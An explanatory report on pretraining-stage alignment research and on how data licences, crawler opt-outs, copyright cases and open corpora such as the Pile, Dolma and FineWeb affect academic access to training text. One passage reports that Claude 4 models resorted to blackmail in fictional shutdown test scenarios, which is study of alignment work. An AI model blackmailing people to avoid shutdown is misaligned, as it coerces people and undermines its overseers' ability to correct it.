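# Does proprietary training data limit academic research on pretraining-stage alignment?

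## What is pretraining-stage alignment, and what data does studying it take?

A large language model continues a passage of text by assigning a probability to each possible next token, usually a word or part of a word. Alignment is the work of getting a model to behave as its developers, or people more broadly, would want, such as being honest and refusing to help with serious harm. Most of that work happens after the model can already write fluently. Pretraining-stage alignment moves some of it earlier, and covers any attempt to shape a model's values or behaviour by changing the text it first learns from or the objective it learns under. The name is not quite settled. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses it, while *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) calls much the same thing "alignment pretraining".

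Research on pretraining-stage alignment needs a lot of text, and some of the most valuable text is now restricted, meaning that a licence, a block on web crawlers or a copyright claim stops outsiders from freely collecting or sharing it. How much this hinders a university group depends on what the group needs to do with the text.

### The training pipeline

Developers train a model in stages, and pretraining is the first and by far the longest. The model begins with random parameters (the adjustable numbers that fix its behaviour). Software then runs a very large corpus through it and nudges the parameters, again and again, so that each token that really came next becomes a little more probable. Formally, training minimises

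$$-\sum_j \log p(x_j \mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1}),$$

where $x_j$ is the $j$-th token of a document and $p$ is the probability the model gave it. The formula has no term for truth or decency. A slander and its correction count in the same way, as strings to predict. Most of the text comes from the open web, largely through Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives billions of pages; Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, lists code repositories, digitised books, academic papers and Wikipedia among the usual additions.

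Midtraining is a shorter stage that follows pretraining and uses selected, higher-quality text, often with a lot of code, mathematics and worked instructions. Developers use the term loosely. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it partly by size, with a dataset smaller than the pretraining corpus and larger than the data used in later stages. The result is a base model, which will continue a threat as readily as a recipe or a dialogue.

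Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and often then by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring rule rewards the model's good answers.

Pretraining uses far more data than midtraining. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give unusually full figures for a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used 5.5 trillion tokens, while midtraining used runs of 100 billion tokens each, under 2% as much. The model trained on a further 100 billion to learn to handle long documents. Everything up to the finished base model took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, and post-training took about nine days. At $2 per chip-hour, they put the cost at $2.75 million, excluding the research that led to the recipe. Olmo 3 is fully open, meaning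 the institute released its parameters, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies from partway through training).

### Three ways to intervene

Data filtering, the bluntest intervention, removes unwanted documents before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that had never learned biology useful for weapons, so they searched every document for a list of keywords. Their strictest filter removed any document containing two or more of the keywords, about 8% of the pretraining corpus.

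A less drastic option is to keep the bad text but label it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used an automatic scorer to rate each sentence or line of code, then put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learns to write both kinds of text and which marker goes with each. Anyone using the model then starts it with the "good" marker. This method, called conditional training, is one of several they compared for training on preference labels.

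The remaining approach adds curated text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person moral reflections into about a tenth of their documents, which lengthened the corpus by only 0.55%. Rewriting falls between removing and adding text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) covers a version in which a harmful passage keeps its useful facts but gains an explanation of the danger. Minder and colleagues count rewriting as a separate approach, but it requires the original text just as filtering does, so the distinction hardly matters for data access.

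### Why early text might outlast later training

Post-training could, in principle, simply overwrite whatever the base model had picked up. There are reasons to doubt that it does.

The effects of pretraining may be hard to override partly because pretraining uses so much more data than alignment training. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) compare a trained model to springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches a stiff spring less than a weak one. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness in their analysis. When further training disturbs the model, its fit to each earlier dataset shifts in inverse proportion to that dataset's size, so if the pretraining corpus is a thousand times larger than the alignment data, the model's fit to it changes a thousandth as much. The derivation relies on a simplifying assumption about how text is distributed, but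 their experiments are consistent with the result. Models that had trained on more safe examples lost their safety faster when trained on a few unsafe ones, then levelled off, and the effect grew with the amount of pretraining. The models were small by present standards (the largest in that test had seven billion parameters), and the test covered deliberate attempts to undo alignment rather than everyday use.

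Another reason is that safety training doesn't cover every situation. Anthropic's commercial Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional test scenarios where they faced shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mostly to gaps in the safety training, which consisted largely of ordinary chat and included almost no examples of models acting on their own with software tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model falls back on what its pretraining text suggests an AI in such a story would do. Two findings support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, and training on stories about admirable AIs reduced the misbehaviour even though none of the stories were aimed at blackmail. Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for what the model falls back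 on, which is the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour a base model shows when asked to act as a given character, such as an AI assistant.

Text used earlier in training may also affect what a model learns from later training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) reports that two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on the documents used in midtraining.

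The question remains unsettled. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reported mostly negative results. Researchers midtrained a model the size of the company's o4-mini on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs, then trained it to reason. The documents affected its answers to multiple-choice questions on closely related subjects. In chat and in tests of autonomous work, documents about well-behaved AIs had no consistent advantage over those about badly behaved ones. The experiments used one kind of document, and a fairly small amount of it.

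Studies also disagree about when to add the text, which affects how much data a researcher needs. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding it only near the end of base-model training. Minder and colleagues found that adding it from the start did more for a model's values, and that the gap widened with scale. If adding it late is good enough, an outside researcher can take someone else's partly trained base model and needs only a few hundred million well-chosen tokens. Otherwise, the researcher needs a whole corpus and the computing power to train on it from the start.

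### Five meanings of "access to data"

People who say that researchers lack access to training data can mean quite different things.

They may mean reading documents from it. Six trillion tokens are too many to read in full, but a sample shows what sort of text the data contains.

They may mean searching it, which is finding or counting every passage of some kind across the whole corpus. A researcher can do this through an index someone else runs, without holding the text. Ettinger and colleagues had to search the pretraining data when they checked that their reinforcement-learning questions were not already in it.

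Altering a corpus and retraining on it requires more. A researcher needs a complete copy, permission to change it or a willingness to do so without permission, and enough computing power to train a new model on the result.

Permission to train on a dataset may not include permission to share an altered version of it. A library, for example, might hold a newspaper archive on terms that allow analysis and training but forbid redistributing the text. Other groups could then read about an experiment that used the archive but couldn't rerun it.

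Lastly, people may mean knowing what a deployed model was trained on. Barolo notes that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually disclose a cutoff date, a rough size or the main sources, but keep the detailed composition private. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often disclose no more than that. Ettinger and colleagues point out that this can mislead outside researchers. If a model's midtraining data already contained the test questions, rewarding its answers by a meaningless rule can raise its score as much as rewarding the correct ones. An outsider who cannot inspect the data may mistake that gain for a discovery about reinforcement learning.

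### What one experiment needed

Take the simplest comparison in Tice and colleagues' work. They had two models of 6.9 billion parameters. The baseline learned from 500 billion tokens of web text drawn from DCLM, an open corpus (one that anyone can download), and then from 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The other got the same text plus about 1% extra, made up of synthetic stories, articles and papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. Faced with such choices, the baseline picked the misaligned option 45% of the time and the model with the added text 9%, and a good part of the gap survived identical post-training. (The match is not perfect. The added text changed the order of the training data, and they could not afford repeat runs to measure how much models vary by chance.)

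Altering the training data and retraining the model was the only way to be confident that the added slice caused the difference, because any two existing models differ in many ways.

Adding documents to a corpus does not require knowing what it already holds, so reading and searching it mattered less. Both did matter for a companion model trained on a corpus with most discussion of AI removed, because Tice and colleagues had to run a blocklist over the entire corpus. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data.

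Tice and colleagues could have got their result without sharing anything, but sharing still helped. Their baseline was a model that O'Brien and colleagues had already trained and released, which saved them a pretraining run. They estimate that each of their own runs took roughly 20,000 H100 hours, which is about $40,000 at the price Ettinger and colleagues use. OpenAI's test used the documents that Tice and colleagues had published.

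The comparison did not require knowing what ChatGPT or Claude was trained on. Researchers would need to know that to claim that a particular commercial assistant misbehaves because of stories about misbehaving AIs in its training data.

Language models, some of them closed commercial ones, wrote the slice, and the text was not restricted. A researcher studying how a licensed news archive affects a model's values could not generate the archive and would have to obtain it.

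### The claim as a chain

The worry about proprietary data is that licences concentrate text in a few firms, so independent researchers lose access to it and don't run experiments they otherwise would have. Any one of these three claims could be false even if the other two are true.

Showing that deals with publishers concentrate text in a few companies would require an estimate of how many useful tokens the deals cover that open corpora lack, and evidence that the terms are exclusive or the prices too high for a university. Announcements of the deals prove little. The case is weaker if the same pages survive in older web crawls, or if publishers will sell to anyone.

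Researchers do not necessarily lose access to data when a firm gains it. Signs of a loss would include corpora being withdrawn, new versions missing whole categories of text, or archives refusing access to academics. Large corpora that remain free to download would be evidence against a loss, as would legal exceptions for research. The answer may well differ between the five kinds of access, since a court could stop a group from sharing a corpus but still let it train on one. Secrecy about deployed models is largely a separate issue, because a company could publish a list of its sources without releasing any of the text.

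The missing experiments are the hardest part to establish, because nobody publishes a paper on an experiment they didn't run. Good evidence would be projects that researchers dropped because they lacked text, or questions that only restricted text can answer and that nobody outside the companies has studied. Evidence on the other side would be researchers who have all the text they want but lack something else, and there is already some of this. Tice and colleagues attribute their lack of repeat runs to the cost of pretraining, and they thank the groups behind open data and code for sparing them the job of scraping a corpus. The data gap they do mention is a shortage of open post-training examples about catastrophic misalignment, which publishers are not withholding. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training each model at a modest level of skill to save computing power for more filtering runs.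 But these groups had chosen questions that open text could answer, so they had little reason to complain about the text they lacked.

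## How much text have licences and crawler blocks put out of reach?

Nobody has published a count of the tokens that licences and crawler blocks have closed off. Researchers have counted data deals and websites instead, and estimating an amount of text from either takes some arithmetic and guesswork.

### What the companies bought

Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, found 73 publicly known data deals. News accounted for 26, academic material for 15 and user posts on sites such as Reddit for 14, and most of the rest covered images. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 and Google in six. Neither side had disclosed a price in 57 deals. The other 16 total $677.3 million, a low estimate because they used the bottom of the range wherever a source gave one.

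Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, documented only 24 transactions but noted whether each was exclusive. These are their main entries for text:

| Seller | Buyer | Reported price | Exclusive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp (newspapers) | OpenAI | over $250 million for five years | yes |
| Reddit (forum) | Google | about $60 million a year | no |
| New York Times | Amazon | $20–25 million a year | no |
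| Dotdash Meredith (magazines) | OpenAI | at least $16 million a year | no |
| Wiley (academic) | Anthropic, Amazon, Perplexity | $23 million | no |
| Taylor & Francis (academic) | Microsoft | about $10 million | no |
| HarperCollins (books) | Microsoft | $5,000 a title | not stated |

A 2026 round-up by Quartz reports a second Wiley deal, worth $21 million, and an agreement between the Financial Times and OpenAI worth $5 million to $10 million a year. Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, expected more than $75 million from AI deals in a single year. Even the disclosed figures are somewhat uncertain. Quartz attributes Wiley's $23 million to one unnamed technology company, while Oderinwale and Kazlauskas name three buyers.

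A non-exclusive licence does not by itself put text out of researchers' reach. Microsoft's deal, for example, leaves Taylor & Francis free to license the same journals to a university. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas conclude that most licences are non-exclusive, and they mark only one text licence, News Corp's, as exclusive. That entry needs confirming, because Quartz describes the deal without mentioning exclusivity, as does the copyright scholar Matthew Sag in ProMarket, a University of Chicago site on competition policy.

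Some of the deals may have little to do with permission to train. Sag points out that Reddit couldn't sue an AI company for copying its users' posts, because Reddit doesn't own the copyright in them. Google and OpenAI seem to have paid mainly for access, through a feed that doesn't break when the site changes its layout. Sag reads OpenAI's deals with News Corp and the German publisher Axel Springer similarly, as payment for getting past the paywall and for permission to show summaries of articles in ChatGPT.

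The text that licences and crawler blocks have put out of reach is probably small next to a pretraining corpus. Sag and a co-author calculated that the New York Times would need about 316,000 years to produce the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3, which implies some 47 million tokens a year. At that rate, a century of the paper would come to less than 5 billion tokens, under a thousandth of what Ettinger and colleagues used to pretrain Olmo 3. But it would make up nearly 5% of one of their 100-billion-token midtraining runs, where quality matters more. Reddit and the academic publishers may well hold more text, but Oderinwale and Kazlauskas give no token count for any deal.

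For a university, price looks like a bigger obstacle than exclusivity. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training Olmo 3 at $2.75 million, which would license 550 books at $5,000 a title. One of Tice and colleagues' training runs cost roughly $40,000, the price of eight books. Publishers might charge a university much less than they charge Microsoft, but the terms are mostly secret, so it's hard to find out. Simon (2024), in *We need clarity about the deals between AI companies and news publishers*, warned that small AI companies with no market price to go by could easily overpay, and a university would be in the same position. No university appears among the buyers in Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's table, but that is weak evidence that universities can't afford the text, since they may not have asked.

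### How websites turn crawlers away

Most website owners have no licensing deals, and they state their wishes in robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on the site. The file names particular crawlers and lists the pages each should avoid. A site can disallow OpenAI's GPTBot while allowing CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl. The file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it, but CCBot follows it.

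Site owners also have some newer signals. The TDM Reservation Protocol lets them reserve their rights against text and data mining in a separate file or in a page's code. Content Signals, which the network company Cloudflare introduced in 2025, adds a line to robots.txt that can allow search engines while refusing AI training. These signals have legal weight in the European Union. Companies there may mine any text they can lawfully reach unless the rightsholder has opted out in a machine-readable form, and developers of general-purpose AI must respect the opt-out. (Research organisations have an exception of their own.)

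Researchers measure opt-outs by downloading these files from a long list of sites and counting how many disallow AI crawlers. The result depends heavily on which sites are on the list.

The best-known figures come from *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit by Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that examines AI training data. The audit covered 14,000 web domains that feed three open corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. According to BetaKit's 2024 news article *Academics, nonprofits caught in middle of data consent fight*, sites holding 5% of the data added restrictions aimed at AI between April 2023 and April 2024. The figure was 25% among the most important sources. Between 45% and 55% of the websites also had terms of service that restricted the use of their data.

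The largest sources were much more likely than others to restrict crawlers. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) cites the audit's finding that 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most tokens had restrictive robots.txt rules, compared with 3.4% of a random sample of domains.

The audit is now more than two years old, and it described sites whose text was already in the corpora. A block that a newspaper added in 2024 did not delete its articles from C4. It kept later crawls from collecting them again, so the loss falls mostly on new text. (Existing corpora can also disappear, as the Pile did from its original host after a copyright complaint, but that takes more than a line in robots.txt.)

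### Who decides to opt out

Lawenda's November 2026 study is much larger and covers ordinary sites as well as big ones. In October Lawenda crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain that Common Crawl had recently recorded, and reached about 3.4 million sites. Only 1.3% of them opted out of AI training, with rates ranging from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

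Lawenda then matched the files against web platforms' templates to see who had written them. Most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs came from Shoptet, which hosts online shops and writes their robots.txt files. Around the end of August 2026, Shoptet began adding a line that refuses AI training unless the shop's owner changes the setting. About 60% of its Czech shops now have the line. Without it, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%. Across the five countries, such defaults produced 15% to 78% of all opt-outs. On platforms where owners have to turn on the opt-out themselves, at most 2.1% do.

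So one company's software update can raise the opt-out rate. The Czech figure is poor evidence that Czech writers object to AI training, and Shoptet could reverse most of the opt-outs by changing the setting back. The figure is also poor evidence of a loss to research, since product pages from small shops are not the text a researcher studying values would miss most.

Lawenda cites a survey in which 48% of the top news sites in ten countries had blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. A 2026 study found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. This gap matters more for alignment research than any national average, because someone who built a corpus and respected every opt-out would lose a lot of careful journalism and keep most of the misinformation.

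Many blocks, however, do not cover CCBot, the Common Crawl crawler that academics depend on. Among sites that opt out by naming crawlers, the share that also blocks CCBot ranges from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland. Text from the other sites can still enter Common Crawl and, from there, an open corpus. Shoptet's line does not block CCBot either. It is a request not to train on the page, so researchers can end up with text they have been asked not to use.

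Lawenda's totals may also be too low. A site that blocks CCBot rarely gets into Common Crawl's records, so it rarely appears on a list made from them. Lawenda checked a random sample of 10,000 domains from the Slovak registry and found an opt-out rate of 4.30%, compared with 2.94% from the Common Crawl list. Some blocking also doesn't appear in robots.txt. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers within its own network, and a site that says yes need not change its robots.txt.

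Estimates of how many sites restrict data use in their terms of service depend heavily on definitions. Lawenda found that fewer than 0.1% of sites refuse text mining or AI training in their terms, while in the 2024 audit roughly half of the sites restricted data use. The audit covered sites that supply training corpora, and "data use" includes much besides AI.

### What the courts have decided

In the United States, the value of a licence depends on whether a developer needs one. Fair use lets people copy protected work without permission in some circumstances. Judges consider, among other things, the purpose of the copying (including whether it is commercial) and its effect on the market for the original. As of 5 November 2026, when Williams (2026) reviewed the cases in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, US courts had not settled whether fair use covers AI training.

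*Bartz v. Anthropic* came close to setting a usable rule. According to the website Record of Record, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on legally acquired books was fair use, but did not excuse Anthropic's use of pirated copies. Anthropic then settled, and on 20 July 2026 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved a payment of $1.5 billion for 482,460 works (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). That is about $3,000 per work, four times the statutory minimum of $750. If an average book runs to 100,000 tokens, the works total about 48 billion tokens, less than 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data.

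Anthropic's payment covers only past copying. It gives the company no right to copy the books again, and their owners can still sue over what Claude writes. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) records three appeals by early September. Two came from law firms left out of the fee award, and the third came from a class member unhappy with the payments and the exclusion of books with unregistered copyrights. None of the appeals would test Alsup's view of fair use, and The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes that the settlement sets no precedent.

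In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta over the use of their books to train Llama. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on 25 June 2025. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found Meta's use highly transformative, meaning that it served a very different purpose from the books, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm. They had no evidence of that harm, though other authors might. MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026) reports that the thirteen asked Chhabria for permission to appeal in June 2026.

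Rightsholders did better in the first AI-training case argued before a federal appeals court. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had trained a rival to the legal database Westlaw on thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law written by its editors. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The ruling may have little bearing on language models, because Ross meant to compete directly with Westlaw and its search engine only found passages in existing court opinions, without writing anything new. However, Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expected its reasoning to be tested in the pending suits.

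The licensing deals may influence how judges rule. In 2025 the lower court in the Ross case counted lost opportunities to license data as part of the market harm, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explained. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightsholders, made a similar argument in a brief against OpenAI, whose case in New York had not got past the summary-judgment stage by October. The argument is that if a market for training licences exists, copying without a licence damages it. If judges accept this, each new deal would make it a little harder to train without paying, and the price of text would rise for everyone, including buyers who never signed an exclusive contract.

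There is no settled price for training on a book. Microsoft paid $5,000 per book for a licence, and Anthropic is paying about $3,000 per book for having used pirated copies. Under Alsup's reasoning, a researcher who buys an ordinary copy would owe nothing more for training on it, but another judge could disagree. The defendants in all these cases are companies. A university might fare better because its purpose isn't commercial, but it would still be taking a legal risk, since no court has decided the question for a university.

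### Does licensing favour the largest firms?

The economist Christian Peukert, writing in the same ProMarket series as Sag, thinks that licensing will leave AI in the hands of a few companies. Much of the cost of a licence comes from negotiating the contract, auditing the data and fitting it into the training pipeline, and a small developer pays about as much for that as a large one. Early access or a volume discount can have a similar effect to an exclusive contract. Firms with better text build better models and attract more users, which helps them pay for more licences. Peukert also expects concentration among sellers, because independent writers can't bargain as large publishers can.

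Sag replies, in effect, that licences can't supply a corpus. Only a few owners hold enough text, with clear enough rights, to be worth negotiating with. A single book or post adds almost nothing to a model, so negotiating a licence for it would cost more than any buyer would pay. Collective licensing works for music because somebody can record which songs get played. There is no reliable way to tell which documents influenced a language model's answer, so a collecting society would have to split its income among everyone who had ever posted online, and most shares would be too small to be worth sending.

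The two positions can be reconciled. If Sag is right about volume, a group without licences still has nearly everything that goes into a general corpus, and Peukert's concern applies only to text that the web cannot replace, such as paywalled journalism, recent scholarship and books. Peukert offers little direct evidence about whether that text makes much difference to a model. The one experiment described in the article tested personalised news recommendations, rather than the effect of a newspaper archive on a language model. It found that the recommendations stopped working after about a day and a half without fresh data on what each reader had clicked.

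Whether courts consider training fair use matters more to universities than either argument. If courts decide that training on web pages requires permission, the scale Sag points to becomes a serious problem for universities, because nobody could sell them a licence for most of an open corpus. Peukert proposes a statutory licence that would let any developer train on copyrighted web text for a regulated fee. If courts find that such training is fair use, universities can keep using the open web and would need to pay only for paywalled text.

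### What academic institutes report

Public accounts of the damage these restrictions have done to academic research are mostly testimony. Roxana Sultan, chief data officer of the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, told BetaKit in 2024 that the restrictions were "certainly very visible to us". Longpre also told BetaKit that large companies could afford licences and sophisticated crawlers, and that the restrictions were hardest on small firms, web archives, academics and nonprofits.

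Longpre also described how blocks aimed at AI companies affect researchers. Tens of thousands of academic articles have drawn on text collected by Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, but AI companies can train on the same collections. A publisher that wants to keep its text from those companies may therefore block the archives too. It can use robots.txt to block specific crawlers, but not to allow only non-commercial use.

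This is believable and fits the measurements of who blocks CCBot, but it is testimony from two people, one of whom was speaking about an audit that Longpre had led. In the article, neither named a dataset that an institute had lost or a project it had given up, and neither was talking about alignment. Sultan also said that models did not necessarily need copyrighted text to keep improving, and that developers could make a lot of progress with open and synthetic data.

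## Which open corpora can researchers use, and how secure is their supply?

A university group can download several trillion tokens of text for free to pretrain a model, about as much as Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3. Most of that text comes from Common Crawl, so the big corpora overlap a good deal and are vulnerable to any disruption of that source. Of the eight corpora below, only the Common Pile and Common Corpus aim to include nothing but text that anyone may legally reuse.

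| Corpus | Released | Size | Main sources | Licence on the dataset | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | December 2020 | 800 GB, 300 billion tokens | 22 sources, including web pages, papers, books and code | none for the whole | gone from its first host; unofficial and partial copies remain |
| Dolma | August 2023 | 3 trillion tokens | Common Crawl, code, papers, Reddit | ODC-By | yes |
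| DCLM-Baseline | June 2024 | 4 trillion tokens | Common Crawl | CC BY | yes |
| FineWeb | April 2024 | 15 trillion tokens at release | Common Crawl | ODC-By | yes |
| Dolma 3 | November 2025 | about 6 trillion tokens | Common Crawl, science PDFs, code | ODC-By | yes |
| Common Pile | June 2025 | 8 TB | public-domain books, government documents, papers, code | each text's own | yes |
| Common Corpus | November 2024 | 2 trillion tokens | old books and newspapers, government documents, code, papers | each text's own | yes |
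| Nemotron-CC | December 2024 | 6.3 trillion tokens | Common Crawl, partly rewritten by language models | Common Crawl's terms; Nvidia's own agreement for later releases | yes, with terms to accept for later releases |

(ODC-By and CC BY are standard licences that let people reuse and share something if they credit its makers.)

### The main corpora

EleutherAI, a nonprofit that began as a group of volunteers, built the Pile to train its own models. According to EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1*, no developer had previously released a pretraining dataset close to that size. The Pile is small by present standards, with about a twentieth as many tokens as Olmo 3's pretraining run. Web pages make up less than a third of it, and the rest includes biomedical papers, court opinions, film subtitles and emails from the energy company Enron.

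The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made Dolma for its first Olmo models. Dolma is ten times the size of the Pile and consists mostly of web pages.

DCLM came out of a contest to compare ways of filtering web text. The organizers, a large group from universities and companies, gave everyone the same raw pool of 240 trillion tokens and the same recipe for training a model on the filtered text. DCLM-Baseline is the text that their own best filter kept, under 2% of the pool. Tice et al. and O'Brien et al. both took their web text from it. The raw pool is public too, so researchers can filter it differently.

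Hugging Face, whose website hosts most open models and datasets, created FineWeb. The dataset began with 96 web crawls going back to 2013, and the company has since added newer ones. A subset, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens from pages that a classifier labeled educational.

Dolma 3, built by Ettinger and colleagues, draws more on non-web sources than DCLM or FineWeb does. About three-quarters of its training mix is web pages, and about a seventh is text from science PDFs, which Ai2 converted with its own software.

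The Common Pile, EleutherAI's successor to the Pile, took two years to build and involved many partners, including the Vector Institute, Hugging Face and Ai2. Common Corpus comes from Pleias, a French company. Nearly half of it is books and newspapers, most of them old enough that their copyright has expired. A model that learned about morals only from those texts would learn rather dated views.

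Nvidia's Nemotron-CC is unusual because language models wrote 1.9 trillion of its 6.3 trillion tokens, mainly by rephrasing web pages or turning them into questions and answers. Later Nemotron releases added code, mathematics and more languages. The corpus is an awkward choice for studying how ordinary web text affects a model's values, since some of the synthetic text may already sound like an assistant.

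### How a crawl becomes a corpus

Common Crawl saves each page as the website's server sent it, including menus, scripts and cookie notices. The first step is to extract the main text and discard the rest. Common Crawl also supplies extracted plain text, but the FineWeb and DCLM teams both got better models by extracting the text from the original pages themselves. Very long documents may be incomplete whatever the method, because Common Crawl cut them off at 1 MiB until March 2025 and has cut them off at 5 MiB since.

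The next step is deduplication, because the web is full of copies and a corpus made from many crawls contains the same page many times. Comparing every pair of pages would take too long, so the FineWeb team used a shortcut called MinHash. Software splits each page into overlapping runs of five words. The similarity $s$ of two pages is the number of distinct runs they share divided by the total number of distinct runs in the two pages. A hash function assigns each run a number that looks random, and the software records the smallest number for each page. Two pages have the same smallest number with probability $s$.

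One such match means little, so the team used 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight. It counted two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers agreed in at least one group, which happens with probability

$$1-(1-s^8)^{14}.$$

The method flags 92% of page pairs that are 80% similar, 77% of pairs that are 75% similar, and only about 5% of pairs that are 50% similar. It catches most near-copies and usually leaves alone pages that merely quote the same passage.

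The FineWeb team found that deduplicating all the crawls together produced worse models than deduplicating each crawl separately, so FineWeb still has copies of the same page from different years. Anyone who wants to remove a text, such as a well-known story about a murderous AI, has to find every copy.

Quality filtering discards most of what is left. Some filters are simple rules, such as dropping a page if few of its lines end in punctuation. Others use a classifier, a small model that scores pages. DCLM trained its classifier to pick out text resembling either instructions with answers or popular posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. It kept the top-scoring pages, about a tenth of the pages it scored.

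That filter probably shapes a model's values to some extent, though nobody designed it to, because it lets in pages that patiently answer a question more easily than rants. Dolma goes further and excludes web text that a classifier marked as hateful or obscene. An alignment researcher who applies another toxicity filter to Dolma may therefore see a smaller effect than the same filter would have on raw pages. For a fair test, the researcher would have to start from something like the DCLM pool, which is much more work.

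In the last step, mixing, the makers decide how much of the corpus should be code, papers or web pages on a given subject, and whether to repeat the best documents. For Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained many small models on different mixtures to predict which would work best at full size. They also included several copies of the web pages with the highest quality scores. They started with a pool of about 9 trillion tokens and ended with a mix of about 6 trillion.

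### What an open licence covers

ODC-By, the licence on Dolma, FineWeb and Dolma 3, covers rights in the collection as a whole and expressly excludes copyright in the individual items. Ai2 can let anyone copy its selection of pages, but it can't license a newspaper article among them because it doesn't own the copyright.

An openly licensed corpus must meet a stricter test, because every text in it has to be in the public domain or under a licence that permits reuse and sharing. EleutherAI adopted the Open Knowledge Foundation's standard, which requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and redistribute the work for any purpose. This excludes text released only for non-commercial use, even though those terms might have been sufficient for university research.

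Applying the test was slow. Good tools exist for detecting licences in code, but EleutherAI found automatic detection too unreliable for other works, so it used metadata from trusted sources and manual checks. Some works have a false licence because whoever posted them had no right to grant one, a problem known as licence laundering. Public-domain works are harder still to check, because public-domain status varies from country to country and only a minority of the works had a standard mark to indicate it. No widely used open licence explicitly mentions AI, so EleutherAI relied on the licences' broad wording.

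Of the eight, only the Common Pile and Common Corpus were built to pass this test, and even they can contain mistakes. DCLM and FineWeb are open corpora, but most of their pages are under ordinary copyright. Dolma and Dolma 3 combine Wikipedia and permissively licensed code with a great deal of unlicensed web text. The Pile had the same mixture as Dolma, plus many pirated books. It's unclear whether Nvidia's rewriting changes the copyright status of the text, since a close paraphrase can still infringe.

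For a university, the difference matters most when it wants to publish. A group can remove documents from the Common Pile, add others and post the result, with little to worry about beyond giving credit and following the terms of each licence. If it does the same with FineWeb, it is redistributing copyrighted pages and taking on much the same legal risk as Hugging Face did. It could avoid some of that by publishing only the list of documents it removed, together with its code. The list would be enough for another group to rebuild the altered corpus, as long as the original stays online. (Openly licensed text also costs less in performance than people tend to assume, though models trained on FineWeb still do better.)

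### What happened to the Pile

The pirated books were a component called Books3, which made up about 12% of the Pile. Shawn Presser, an independent developer, assembled it in 2020 from roughly 197,000 books on Bibliotik, a site for sharing e-books illegally. Presser wanted people outside the big companies to have the sort of training data that OpenAI seemed to have.

The Eye, a volunteer-run archive, hosted the Pile and offered its Books3 component as a free download for nearly three years. In the summer of 2023, the Danish Rights Alliance, an anti-piracy group that acts for publishers and authors, sent The Eye a takedown notice, and the archive removed Books3. Hugging Face disabled access to Books3 through its site that autumn. The rest of the Pile later disappeared from The Eye. Someone then posted a version on Hugging Face that leaves out Books3 and four other components with copyright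 problems.

The complaint concerned one component, yet researchers lost their standard source for the whole corpus. The Pile had been useful partly because so many people used it. If two groups train different architectures on identical text, any difference in the results comes from the architectures. EleutherAI cites RWKV and Mamba as new architectures whose developers used the Pile for such comparisons. Korbak and colleagues also drew on the Pile for alignment experiments on toxic text and leaked personal details, so repeating those experiments exactly now depends on unofficial copies.

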